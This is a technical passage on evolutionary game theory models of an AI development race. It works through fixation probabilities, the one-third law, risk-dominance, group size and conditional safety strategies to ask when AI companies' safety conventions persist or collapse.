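The fixation probability also gives a definition of stability for finite populations. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues propose that a strategy is an ESS in a population of a given size if it passes two tests against each possible mutant:

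1. Selection opposes *invasion*, which means that a single mutant earns less than the other members of the population.
2. Selection opposes *replacement*, which means that the mutant's fixation probability is below the neutral value.

In an infinite population, the original ESS conditions are enough, because mutants that decline when rare never become common. In a finite population, such mutants may become common by chance and then start to earn more than everyone else. A mutant can therefore fail the first test for invasion and still be more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

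In the race model, a lone unsafe developer earns q in units of B/W, where q is the risk-adjusted speed. Each of its rivals meets one unsafe developer and Z − 2 safe ones, and so earns (Z − 2)/(2(Z − 1)). The safe convention passes the invasion test when

$$q<\frac{Z-2}{2(Z-1)}$$

For the replacement test, Nowak and colleagues derive a condition that applies when selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have only a slight influence on who spreads. With the reduced payoffs of the race model, it becomes

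$$q<\frac{2(Z-2)}{5Z-4}$$

The right-hand side is smaller than in the invasion test whenever the population is larger than two, so the replacement test is harder to pass. The table gives the disaster risks that correspond to the two conditions at s = 1.5.

| Developers | Disaster risk above which a lone unsafe developer earns less than its rivals | Disaster risk above which weak selection opposes an unsafe takeover |
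|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| very many | 0.67 | 0.73 |

As the population grows, the first column of thresholds approaches the ESS threshold of 0.67, but a gap remains between that threshold and the second column no matter how many developers there are. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the original ESS conditions are necessary but not sufficient in large populations. In small populations, the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, because a strategy can meet them and fail the new ones, or the reverse.

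With two developers, one safe and one unsafe, the risk of disaster protects the safe convention only if disaster is certain. The unsafe developer wins every race between them, so the safe developer gains nothing, while the unsafe one keeps its gains whenever disaster doesn't strike.

### The one-third law

The replacement threshold for very large populations comes from what Nowak and colleagues call the *one-third law*. It applies when each of two strategies does better than the other once it is common, as safe and unsafe development do above a disaster risk of 0.67. Under weak selection in a large population, a mutant's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value if its invasion barrier is below one third.

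The law follows from the formula for ρ. When β is very small, each exponential is close to 1 plus its exponent (which is negative when the mutants are ahead), and the formula simplifies to

$$Z\rho\approx 1+\frac{\beta}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{Z-1}(Z-j)\,\Delta(j)$$

Whether selection helps the mutant therefore depends on a weighted sum of its lead at every stage of a takeover. The weight Z − j is largest at the beginning, because a mutant must pass through the early stages to reach the later ones. Under these weights, the average share of mutants in a large population is one third. The lead changes linearly with the mutants' share, so the weighted sum is positive exactly when mutants are ahead when they make up one third of the population.

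Traulsen and Hauert express the same idea in terms of encounters. Over an invasion, the mutant meets its own type in about a third of its interactions and the established type in the rest.

At an unsafe share of one third, safe developers earn 1/3 in the reduced form of the race and unsafe ones earn 5q/6. Unsafe developers are ahead if q is above 2/5, so weak selection favours their takeover when

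$$p_r<1-\frac{2}{5s}$$

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.73, where the barrier is indeed 33%. Between 0.67 and 0.73 the safe convention is an ESS in the original sense, yet one unsafe developer has a better-than-neutral chance of overturning it, because unsafe developers earn only slightly less than safe ones while they are rare and much more once they are common.

Nowak and colleagues proved the one-third law for a reproduction process, in which fitter individuals are more likely to leave a copy of themselves. *To Regulate or Not* and the papers that build on it use imitation instead, but the law still applies because *Universality of weak selection* (2010) derives the same condition for imitation by pairwise comparison. The two kinds of process usually match only under weak selection. In *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, Wu, Bauer and colleagues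 (2014) looked for a reproduction process and an imitation process that give identical fixation probabilities in every game at every selection intensity. If copying depends only on the payoff difference, and reversing the difference turns the probability of copying into the probability of not copying, the only such pair combines the Fermi function with fitness that rises exponentially with payoff. Nowak and colleagues used fitness that rises linearly with payoff.

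The law's requirement of very weak selection is a more serious restriction. Traulsen and Hauert state that the product of population size and selection intensity must be far below 1. When it is far above 1, the outcome approaches that of an infinite population, and a mutant at a disadvantage while rare almost never takes over. In the race model, the relevant product is Z × β × B/W, because B/W sets the scale of the payoffs. With Han and colleagues' usual values, this is 100 × 0.1 × 100 = 1,000.

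The law is therefore of little use for the published examples. At a disaster risk of 0.7 the barrier is 18%, well below a third, so the law predicts that selection favours an unsafe takeover. When β times B/W is 0.01, selection does favour it, but only slightly, with a fixation probability about 2% above the neutral value. At the published intensity, where β times B/W is 10, the fixation probability among 100 developers is about 0.0014, a seventh of the neutral value.

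*Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that a similar law may not hold when population size fluctuates, as it can in an industry that companies enter and leave.

### Five developers and a hundred

A probability of 0.0014 suggests that the barrier works well even in a finite population. Larger unsafe groups are more likely to take over. With the same payoffs and 100 developers, the probability is 0.02 for an unsafe group of five, 0.11 for a group of 10, 0.49 for 17 and 0.90 for 25. In an infinite population the probability would jump from 0 to 1 at the barrier, but here it rises steeply around the barrier, so a group of 10 can take over even though it starts below it.

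The population of 100 is an assumption, though, and a high one for the leading AI companies. Z is the number of developers who can copy one another. If a few leading laboratories mostly watch each other, Z may be closer to five for them, even if hundreds of other companies build AI systems.

Suppose then that one developer in five is unsafe, with the disaster risk still at 0.7 and β times B/W at 10. It earns 0.45. Each safe developer has four possible rivals, three safe and one unsafe, and earns 0.375 on average. The unsafe developer is ahead immediately, and its lead widens with each rival that follows it:

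| Unsafe developers out of 5 | Unsafe payoff | Safe payoff | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.250 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0 | 0.281 |

Multiplying the leads by 10 and putting them into the formula gives

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.75}+e^{-2.19}+e^{-4.31}+e^{-7.13}}\approx 0.63$$

An unsafe developer with a given speed and risk of disaster is about 450 times as likely to spread its practice to everyone in an industry of five developers as in an industry of 100.

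Comparing this developer's 20% share with the 18% barrier slightly understates the problem, because the barrier formula is for an infinite population, where an unsafe developer sometimes races against other unsafe developers. A lone unsafe developer never does. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, give the exact number of mutants at which the two strategies earn the same when no player plays against itself. At a disaster risk of 0.7, that number is 17.2 in a population of 100 but slightly below zero in a population of five, so five developers have no barrier.

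Between these sizes, the invasion and replacement tests come apart:

| Developers | Average payoff of the safe ones when one is unsafe | Fixation probability of the unsafe one | Relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.474 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.490 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |

The lone unsafe developer earns 0.45 in every row. In a population of 10 or fewer, it earns more than its safe rivals, so it succeeds at both invasion and replacement. In a population of 20, it earns slightly less than they do, but it needs only a few lucky steps to reach the point where copying favours it, so its chance of taking over is still more than twice the neutral value. The safe convention passes both tests only at around 50 developers.

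A larger population has more members who might start cutting corners, which could offset the lower chance that each one succeeds. Nowak and colleagues account for this with a rate of evolution, equal to the mutation rate times the population size times ρ. The last column of the table shows this rate relative to the rate for a neutral mutant. It falls from 3.1 with five developers to 0.14 with 100, so the whole industry converts about 22 times less often in the larger population, even though lone corner-cutters appear 20 times as often.

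### Getting ahead by holding others back

The unsafe developer in the group of five has made itself worse off. Every developer earned 0.5 before it changed its practice, and it now earns 0.45. It leads only because the change reduced its rivals' earnings by more than its own.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the ESS to finite populations like this one. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* that the strategy with the highest payoff in a finite population may not have the highest payoff *relative to others*, and that selection acts on the relative payoff. When one member of a population of five inflicts losses on the others, those losses fall on the four competitors it has to beat, whereas in a population of a million they are spread too thinly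 to affect its standing.

Biologists call behaviour of this kind *spite*. Taylor and colleagues use a game to show how strongly it can affect the outcome. In the game, strategy A earns more than strategy B against any opponent: 3.1 rather than 3 against A, and 1.02 rather than 1 against B. A always wins in an infinite population. But when the two meet, B gets 3 and A gets 1.02, so in populations of up to 21 selection favours B's takeover and opposes A's. In populations between 31 and 50 it opposes both takeovers, and from 102 upwards it favours A in every respect.

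Unsafe development fits this pattern, since an unsafe developer earns q against a safe rival that earns nothing. Taylor and colleagues prove that a strategy with this kind of head-to-head advantage invades and replaces the other if the population is small enough. The size limit depends on the disaster risk. At a risk of 0.7, the limit is 10 developers under the stricter reading, which requires the lone mutant to be ahead from the start, while at 0.9 the limit is two.

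The same tendency appears in economic contests, where rivals spend money or effort to win a prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* studies contests that are costly to enter and finds that players enter more often and exert more effort when their strategies are evolutionarily stable in a finite population than at a Nash equilibrium.

How far this result applies to AI companies depends on what a developer looks at when it decides whether to change its practice. A company that compared this year's earnings with last year's would notice a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 and might go back to taking precautions. Developers in the model can't do this because, under pairwise comparison, they don't remember their past earnings and see only that one competitor is earning more than they are. One unsafe developer can therefore lead an industry of five into a state in which everyone earns 0.225, even though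 each developer that switched saw the change as an improvement.

The result also depends on counting payoffs per round. If payoffs are counted per race instead, a lone unsafe developer in a group of five earns 0.3 at the same disaster risk, against 0.375 for its rivals. With equally strong selection, its fixation probability falls from 0.63 to 0.17, just under the neutral value of 0.2. Unsafe practice would no longer spread easily through the small industry, but its chance of spreading would still be more than 100 times that of a lone unsafe developer among 100 competitors when payoffs are counted per round.

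## Risk-dominance: which convention lasts longer over time

A fixation probability describes a takeover in one direction. The reverse can also happen, when a single developer in an unsafe industry adopts precautions and the rest copy it. Mutation keeps producing both kinds of newcomer, so over a long enough period an industry moves back and forth between the two conventions. It spends more time in the convention that takes over more easily, and *risk-dominance* is the test for which one does.

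### The better bet against an unknown rival

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk-dominance for games with several Nash equilibria. One equilibrium may give every player a higher payoff, which makes it *payoff-dominant*, while another is the better choice for a player who doesn't know what the rival will do. When two players choose between the same two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to use either. "Risk" here means the risk of misjudging the rival, not the risk of disaster.

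In a short race, a safe developer facing such a rival earns 1/4 on average, in units of B/W, and an unsafe one earns 3q/4. Safety is therefore risk-dominant when q is below 1/3, which means

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.78. This is the boundary that Han and colleagues draw between the dilemma and compliance zones.

Between disaster risks of 0.67 and 0.78, the race is a *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters who trust each other can catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the other does better to catch a hare alone. At a disaster risk of 0.70, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.225. Yet a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects 0.25 from safety and 0.34 from cutting corners. Cutting corners has the higher expected payoff because a developer who does so against a safe rival earns only 0.05 less than it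 would have by being safe, while one who takes precautions against an unsafe rival earns 0.225 less than it would have by cutting corners.

### Comparing the two takeovers

The race papers define risk dominance by comparing fixation probabilities. In their follow-up on incentives, Han and colleagues call a strategy risk-dominant if it is more likely to spread from one developer to a whole population using the other strategy than the reverse. It isn't obvious that this definition should agree with Harsanyi and Selten's, because their players reason about a rival, whereas the developers in these models only copy others.

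For the copying process in the race model, the comparison has a short exact formula. Take any two strategies A and B, with these payoffs to the row player (the letters here are not the race model's b and c):

$$
\begin{array}{c|cc}
 & \text{A} & \text{B}\\ \hline
\text{A} & a & b\\
\text{B} & c & d
\end{array}
$$

Let $\rho_A$ be the probability that a single A takes over a population of B, and $\rho_B$ the probability of the opposite takeover. In the derivation of the fixation probability, each additional A raised the chance of an A takeover by the previous improvement multiplied by $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where Δ is now A's lead in average payoff. The last of these improvements, from Z − 1 users of A to Z, equals the chance that a lone remaining B would have won, which is $\rho_B$. The improvement at the start is $\rho_A$. Linking the two gives

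$$\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B}=e^{\beta\left(\Delta(1)+\Delta(2)+\dots+\Delta(Z-1)\right)}$$

Only the sum of the leads remains. To find it, add up the average payoffs over every possible number of A users from 1 to Z − 1. The payoffs a and d each enter with total weight (Z − 2)/2, because no developer races against itself, and b and c each enter with total weight Z/2. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B}=\exp\left\{\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(Z-2)(a-d)+Z(b-c)\Big]\right\}$$

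In a large population, the sign of the bracket depends on whether a + b exceeds c + d. Harsanyi and Selten make the same comparison when a rival is equally likely to play either strategy, so the definitions agree. Traulsen and Hauert point out that for this copying process the agreement holds at any selection intensity β. A higher β makes the ratio more extreme but cannot change which strategy it favours.

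With the race payoffs, the ratio favours safety when q is below (Z − 2)/(3Z − 2). With 100 developers the disaster risk must exceed 0.78, as in the published formula, and with five it must exceed 0.85. With only two developers, no disaster risk short of certainty is enough. (As before, figures without attribution are calculations from the 2020 payoff matrix, in its reduced form unless the text says otherwise.)

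A strategy can be risk-dominant and still be unlikely to spread. Traulsen and Hauert show that, under weak selection in a large population, selection opposes takeovers in both directions when the barrier lies between one third and two thirds. In the race model, this happens at disaster risks between 0.73 and 0.83. The published threshold of 0.78 is in the middle of that range, so crossing it changes which takeover is more likely, but selection still opposes both.

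### How an industry divides its time

If mutations are so rare that each newcomer's practice either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next newcomer appears, the industry is nearly always in one convention or the other. Han and colleagues treat the conventions as the states of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, and use fixation probabilities to set the chances of moving between them. The chain's *stationary distribution* gives the share of time the industry spends in each convention over the long run.

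With two conventions, the shares follow from a balance. Over a long period the industry must leave the safe convention as often as it returns to it. If $\rho_U$ is the chance that one unsafe developer converts a safe industry and $\rho_S$ is the chance that one safe developer converts an unsafe industry, the balance requires

$$(\text{time safe})\times\rho_U=(\text{time unsafe})\times\rho_S$$

and the share of time spent in the safe convention is

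$$\frac{\rho_S}{\rho_S+\rho_U}$$

The mutation rate cancels out, provided that developers are as likely to adopt precautions without copying anyone as to drop them.

The follow-up paper mostly uses a selection intensity of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the previous section's worked cases. With 100 developers and s = 1.5, the shares at that intensity are as follows.

| Disaster risk | Unsafe share that a safe convention withstands | Share of time in the safe convention |
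|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.78 | 50% | about half |
| 0.80 | 57% | about 90% |
| 0.85 | 71% | above 99.9% |

The change is steep because the ratio of fixation probabilities is exponential. At a disaster risk of 0.75, a safe convention withstands an unsafe minority of 40%, yet the population spends only 3% of its time in it. At β = 0.1, the change is even steeper, and the share of time spent in the safe convention at the same risk is practically zero.

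### Hard to invade, harder to restore

A disaster risk of 0.70 shows how far the tests can diverge. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, a lone unsafe developer has a fixation probability of only 0.0014, so selection protects the safe convention. The ratio formula then gives

$$\frac{\rho_U}{\rho_S}=e^{5\,(45-26.95)}=e^{90.25}\approx 10^{39}$$

A lone safe developer therefore takes over an unsafe industry about once in $10^{42}$ attempts, which in practice means never. Selection also opposes the takeover of a safe industry by an unsafe developer, which is rare but possible.

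An unsafe newcomer starts 0.045 behind its safe rivals and gets ahead only once 17 others are also unsafe, whereas a safe newcomer starts 0.23 behind and needs 82 others to be safe. At the lower intensity of 0.01, about one unsafe attempt in 57 succeeds, compared with one safe attempt in 475,000.

At this disaster risk and β = 0.1, an industry that starts safe is well protected. The safe convention still has a negligible share of the stationary distribution because an industry that loses it almost never returns to it.

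### Counting mutations

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob reached a similar criterion in 1993 by counting mutations. In their approach, players reliably move towards the strategy that is doing better, so chance copying cannot carry a population over its barrier. A population crosses only if enough mutations happen together.

With 100 developers and a disaster risk of 0.70, copying favours unsafe development once 18 developers are unsafe, so leaving the safe convention takes 18 simultaneous mutations. Leaving the unsafe convention takes 83, because copying favours safety only when at most 17 developers are unsafe. If each developer mutates with a small probability ε in each period, the probabilities of these events are roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{18}$ and $\varepsilon^{83}$. As ε shrinks, the second becomes negligible relative to the first, and the population spends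 almost all its time in the unsafe convention, which takes more mutations to leave.

In a race between two developers, the risk-dominant convention is the one whose barrier is above 50%. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) extends risk-dominance to games with any number of players under weak selection, and gives the same 50% rule for two players. The count and the ratio agree here because one strategy's lead over the other changes in a straight line as the mix of strategies in the population changes. If the line crosses zero before the halfway point, the total lead beyond the crossing is larger than the total deficit before it.

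In an industry of five developers with the same disaster risk, a single mutation is enough to leave the safe convention, but all five would have to adopt precautions at once to leave the unsafe one.

### How long the long run is

Neither the ratio nor the mutation count gives the number of years a convention lasts, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each developer reviews its practice four times a year and, in one review out of 1,000, switches without copying anyone. An industry of 100 then produces a newcomer with the other practice every two and a half years on average, and an industry of five produces one every 50 years. Dividing these intervals by the fixation probabilities at a disaster risk of 0.70 gives the average wait for a takeover.

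| Developers | Selection intensity | Average wait for a safe industry to turn unsafe | Average wait for an unsafe industry to turn safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,800 years | more than $10^{42}$ years |
| 100 | 0.01 | 140 years | 1.2 million years |
| 5 | 0.1 | 80 years | 100,000 years |

The time scale is invented, and a mutation rate ten times as high would make every wait ten times shorter. The waits on the right would still be far longer than any policy could plan for. In the first row, a safe industry would probably stay safe for as long as anyone cares about the outcome, even though the stationary distribution assigns almost all the time to unsafe development.

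The more hopeful prediction for the compliance zone has the same problem. At a disaster risk of 0.9 and β = 0.1, about one safe newcomer in 14,000 converts an unsafe industry of 100, so the wait for one success would be about 35,000 years on this timescale. The published example also includes market income and a 0.5 chance of detection in each round, which leave a lone safe developer less far behind. About one in a thousand then succeeds, but the wait is still around 2,500 years. Safety prevails in the long run of the model, but far too late to help an industry that is unsafe today.

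These waiting times are averages, and a takeover may come much sooner. In the industry of five, a safe convention that lasts 80 years on average has about a 12% chance of ending within a decade. The takeover itself is quick. Traulsen and Hauert derive a formula for the average time a successful newcomer needs to convert everyone, which for these five developers is about 24 reviews, or a little over a year. They warn that such times usually vary widely around the average.

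Developers in the model compare average payoffs over complete races against every possible rival, so many races must finish before a developer makes even one decision to copy another. The long run is therefore a long series of races. If the race for the most advanced AI happens only once, the industry's starting convention and the first few unsafe developers matter more than which convention would last longest.

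### More than two developers in one race

So far each race has had two entrants, whatever the size of the population. Now suppose N developers compete in the same race. If all are safe, they finish together and each gets 1/N of the prize. If k of them are unsafe, those k finish first and each gets q/k, in units of B/W, while the safe ones get nothing.

A lone unsafe developer still earns q, because it shares the prize with nobody. Its safe counterparts elsewhere earn only 1/N. In a large population, the safe convention is therefore evolutionarily stable when q is below 1/N:

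$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{Ns}$$

For risk-dominance, compare the payoffs over the whole passage from an all-safe population to an all-unsafe one. Averaged over that passage, a developer is equally likely to meet 0, 1, 2 or any other number of unsafe rivals up to N − 1. A safe developer earns 1/N in only one of these N cases, which averages 1/N². An unsafe developer earns q, q/2, q/3 and so on down to q/N, which averages $qH_N/N$, where

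$$H_N=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N$$

Safety has the higher average when $qH_N$ is below 1/N. This gives the threshold that Han and colleagues publish for any number of teams:

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{N H_N s}$$

With two developers $H_N$ is 1.5, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table gives both thresholds at s = 1.5.

| Developers in a race | Disaster risk above which safety is evolutionarily stable | Disaster risk above which safety is risk-dominant |
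|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The risk above which all-safe is better than all-unsafe stays at 0.33 however many developers compete, so the dilemma zone widens with each additional competitor. In a race of ten, it covers almost every disaster risk above a third. The zone widens because safe developers share the prize, so each one's part shrinks as the field grows, while the reward for being the only one to cut corners does not shrink.

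### Why a low barrier can go with risk-dominance

With two developers per race, safety is risk-dominant exactly when its barrier, the unsafe share it can withstand, is above 50%. This rule fails in larger races. For example, with five developers per race and a disaster risk of 0.95, q is 0.075 and safety is risk-dominant because the risk is above the threshold of 0.94, but the safe convention withstands an unsafe share of only about 34%.

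If x is the unsafe share of a large population, a safe developer earns the prize only when all four rivals are safe too, so the two average payoffs are

$$f_S=\frac{(1-x)^4}{5},\qquad f_U=q\,\frac{1-(1-x)^5}{5x}$$

| Unsafe share | Safe payoff | Unsafe payoff | Lead of the safe developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 0.200 | 0.075 | +0.125 |
| 10% | 0.131 | 0.061 | +0.070 |
| 20% | 0.082 | 0.050 | +0.032 |
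| 34% | 0.038 | 0.039 | about 0 |
| 50% | 0.013 | 0.029 | −0.017 |
| 70% | 0.002 | 0.021 | −0.020 |
| almost 100% | 0.000 | 0.015 | −0.015 |

Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones over only a third of the range, but by up to 0.125. Beyond the barrier, unsafe developers earn more over the remaining two thirds, but never by more than about 0.02, because disaster usually destroys the prize they divide. The ratio of fixation probabilities depends on the sum of these payoff differences, regardless of where they change sign, and the sum favours safety. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, a safe takeover is about 49 times as likely as an unsafe one.

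That margin is fragile because, at a disaster risk of 0.95, the prize terms nearly cancel and the small market terms determine the result. Restoring the usual market income and cost of precautions, with the income divided among the five developers in proportion to speed, reduces the factor from 49 to about 1.2. At a disaster risk of 0.96, the factor in favor of safety is more than 1,000 even with those terms, and safety's barrier is still below 40%. The mismatch between barrier and risk-dominance is therefore real, though 0.95 is close to the edge of the range where it occurs.

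Counting mutations gives the opposite result in both cases. At 0.95, it takes roughly 34 unsafe mutants out of 100 to leave the safe convention and 66 safe ones to leave the unsafe convention, so Kandori, Mailath and Rob's criterion selects unsafe development. The count measures how many developers must switch but ignores how much less they earn by switching. This is appropriate if developers always notice which practice is doing better, however small the difference. If they sometimes copy a rival who earns slightly less, they can drift through the long stretch where safe developers are only 0.02 behind much more easily than through the short one where unsafe developers are 0.125 behind.

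These results also assume that the population is much larger than a single race. If the same five developers make up both the population and the race, one unsafe developer takes the prize from all the others. It earns q and they earn nothing, unless disaster is certain, and it still earns more than the remaining safe developers as others follow it. The safe convention then fails both conditions for stability in a finite population and is not risk-dominant. This may be the more realistic case for a handful of leading laboratories in one winner-take-all contest, and a far worse one for safety than the thresholds for large populations suggest.

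### Group size in an ethics agreement

Smaller groups also favour good conduct in a model with different payoffs. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) examines when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. Its game is a social dilemma rather than a race. Each member of a group starts with the same endowment and may give up a fraction c of it to follow the guidelines. If enough members do so, everyone keeps what they have left. If too few do, everyone in the group, including those who followed the guidelines, loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r.

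LaCroix and Mohseni simulated 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, with the same copying rule as the race model. Their mutation rate of 0.10 is too high for the two-convention shortcut, so they calculated the share of time the population spends at each possible number of cooperators in the long run. Depending on the payoffs, the population settled near universal defection, settled near universal cooperation, or had two stable states, one of defection and one with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. In the last case, the mixture could be stable but still rare in the long run. The race model shows the same difference between stability and long-run frequency at a disaster risk of 0.70.

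Cooperation did better in small groups because each member's choice is more likely to decide the outcome. A researcher who gives up c to cooperate gains only if the group would otherwise have been one cooperator short of the threshold. When half the population cooperates and the threshold is half the group, the chance of this is 0.38 in a group of five and 0.18 in a group of 20. In a group of one, the researcher's choice is always decisive, so cooperating is worthwhile whenever r × m exceeds c.

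LaCroix and Mohseni also offer a proof that larger groups weaken selection for cooperation whatever the mix of strategies, but the result does not hold for every mix. If 80% of researchers cooperate, the chance of being decisive rises from 0.10 in a group of four to 0.15 in a group of five, because a group of four needs two cooperators and a group of five needs three. Their printed formula for average payoffs also has weights that sum to a strategy's share of the population instead of 1, which would make any rare strategy look unprofitable. The argument about decisive members does not rely on that formula and still holds as a broad tendency.

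From this they recommend agreements among small, independent groups, such as single laboratories or professional associations, over one universal set of principles. In the ethics game, splitting a large group into smaller ones changes who suffers when cooperation fails, so each group can protect itself. The advice is harder to apply to a race, because signing a smaller agreement does not reduce the number of competitors a developer faces. If three of five laboratories agree to take precautions and one of the other two skips them, the three still lose the prize.

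## How the answer depends on which strategies are allowed

A laboratory that signs a safety agreement can promise to take precautions whatever others do, or only towards rivals who take them too. Both promises lead to the same behaviour until a rival cuts corners. The tests so far have mostly assumed the unconditional promise, AS. The 2020 race model also includes CS, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Later models add strategies that start unsafe, or that treat signatories and outsiders differently.

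In a short race, the choice between AS and CS hardly matters. Han and colleagues found that adding CS did not change their conditions for safe development in such races. In a long race, where income comes from the market rather than the prize, the two strategies perform very differently.

### Two safe strategies in a long race

The table assumes a race of a million rounds with the usual market income and cost of precautions, a speed advantage of 1.5, and a 0.1 chance of detection in each round. It leaves out the prize because the prize adds at most 0.015 per round.

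| Developer | Against AS | Against CS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| CS | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |
| AU | 2.16(1 − $p_r$) | 1.98(1 − $p_r$) | 1.98(1 − $p_r$) |

An AU developer takes advantage of an AS rival for the whole race, but of a CS rival for only one round. For AS to be risk-dominant over AU, 1 + 0.84 must exceed 4.14(1 − $p_r$), which requires a disaster risk above 0.56. For CS, 1 + 1.98 must exceed 3.96(1 − $p_r$), and a risk above 0.25 is enough. (Figures without attribution are again calculations from the published payoffs.)

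With these payoffs, AS becomes more resistant to invasion than CS once the chance of detection exceeds about 0.38, because a CS developer that retaliates can be caught too. Han and colleagues also report that frequent detection reverses the order.

A disaster risk of 0.4 lies between the two thresholds. For 100 developers with β = 0.1 and rare mutations, Han and colleagues report that the population spends 70% of its time in CS, 17% in AS and 13% in AU. Leaving out one of the safe strategies changes the result a great deal:

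| Strategies in the model | Share of time in AU |
|---|---|
| AS and AU | 96% |
| CS and AU | 5% |
| AS, CS and AU | 13% |

So a modeller who allowed only unconditional safety would conclude that this industry is nearly always unsafe, and one who allowed only conditional safety would conclude that it is nearly always safe. (At this risk the developers themselves would earn slightly more if all were unsafe, 1.19 per round instead of 1. That is why Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races.)

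### How a safe convention can weaken unnoticed

The last row of that table is worse than the middle one because AS lets unsafe developers invade. AS and CS earn the same in a population without unsafe developers, so their shares change only through random imitation, which biologists call *neutral drift*. A single AS developer among 99 CS developers has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over.

Payoffs matter again when a mutant is unsafe. A lone always-unsafe (AU) developer has a 0.3% chance of taking over a population of conditionally safe (CS) developers and a 3.2% chance of taking over one of always-safe (AS) developers. A lone CS developer has a 5.8% chance of taking over an AU population, so the population tends to move from CS to AS, from AS to AU, and back to CS. It spends only 17% of its time in AS, but nearly three quarters of unsafe takeovers start there.

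Game theorists call this an *indirect invasion*, in which a harmless mutant spreads by chance and makes it possible for a harmful one to spread. The problem is familiar from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players meet many times and can respond to each other's past behaviour. García and van Veelen explain that repetition can sustain cooperative strategies, but that unconditional cooperation can be invaded and strategies that never cooperate can also be stable.

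Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever strategy a population follows, some other strategies differ from it only in situations that never arise while everyone follows it. Selection cannot remove those strategies, and one of them may help a third strategy spread. A round of the AI race is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. The argument still applies, since it requires only that AS and CS behave alike when they meet.

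A regulator could therefore inspect every laboratory in a safe industry, find no violations for years, and still not know whether the convention was weakening. To find out, it would have to know what each laboratory planned to do if a rival skipped safety precautions.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes lead to the situations in which two similar strategies act differently, so selection can act on the difference.

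In the long race, mistakes would give AS and CS different payoffs, but they would also make the CS convention only half safe. After one accidental unsafe round, two CS developers take turns copying it, and over a long race with occasional mistakes they spend half their rounds unsafe. Suppose the chance of disaster rises with the share of unsafe rounds. At a disaster risk of 0.4, each CS developer would earn about 1.20 per round, and an AS developer among them only about 1, so AS could no longer drift in.

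### Who bears the risk of retaliation

Much of CS's success in long races comes from its payoff against AU, which the payoff matrix does not reduce for the risk of disaster, even though CS is unsafe in every round after the first.

According to the text of the 2020 paper, a developer's risk grows in proportion to how often it violates precautions, which would give CS almost the same risk as AU. Leaving out the risk to CS makes sense if disaster depends only on the corners that the winner cut, as in the later papers, and it has little effect in a short race. In a long race, however, it lets a company cut corners for nearly a million rounds without any risk, as long as the company stays half a step behind its rival.

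If the printed matrix is right, CS and AU can coexist. An AU developer among CS developers earns 1.98(1 − $p_r$), which is more than their 1 whenever the disaster risk is below 0.495. But a CS developer among AU developers earns 1.98, which is more than theirs at any risk. Each strategy does better when it is rare, so in a very large population both persist. If x is the share of AU, they earn the same when

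$$1+0.98x=1.98(1-p_r)$$

At a disaster risk of 0.4, x is 0.19. CS is not an ESS there, even though it is risk-dominant and makes up 70% of the long-run distribution. In a population that is 81% CS, about a third of all races would still be almost entirely unsafe, because CS developers retaliate whenever they meet AU.

Han and colleagues assume that one strategy always displaces the other before the next mutation, so their calculation does not show this mixture. This assumption is reasonable for 100 developers under the weak selection in this example. In a much larger population, the mixture could last a very long time.

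If CS instead bears the same disaster risk as AU when it retaliates, the coexistence disappears, and CS becomes risk-dominant only above a disaster risk of 0.495, rather than 0.25. At a disaster risk of 0.4, the share of time in AU rises from 13% to about 73%. The finding that conditional safety protects a long race at moderate risk therefore depends on the assumption that retaliation is free of risk, which would be hard to defend for real AI systems.

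### One unsafe round

So far, AS and CS have not faced a rival that is only slightly unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han analyse one in the evolutionary model that accompanies their experiment. Many of their participants began unsafe and then responded to what their rival did, so the model includes *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* (CAS), a strategy that is unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. The model's other three strategies are AS, AU and CS.

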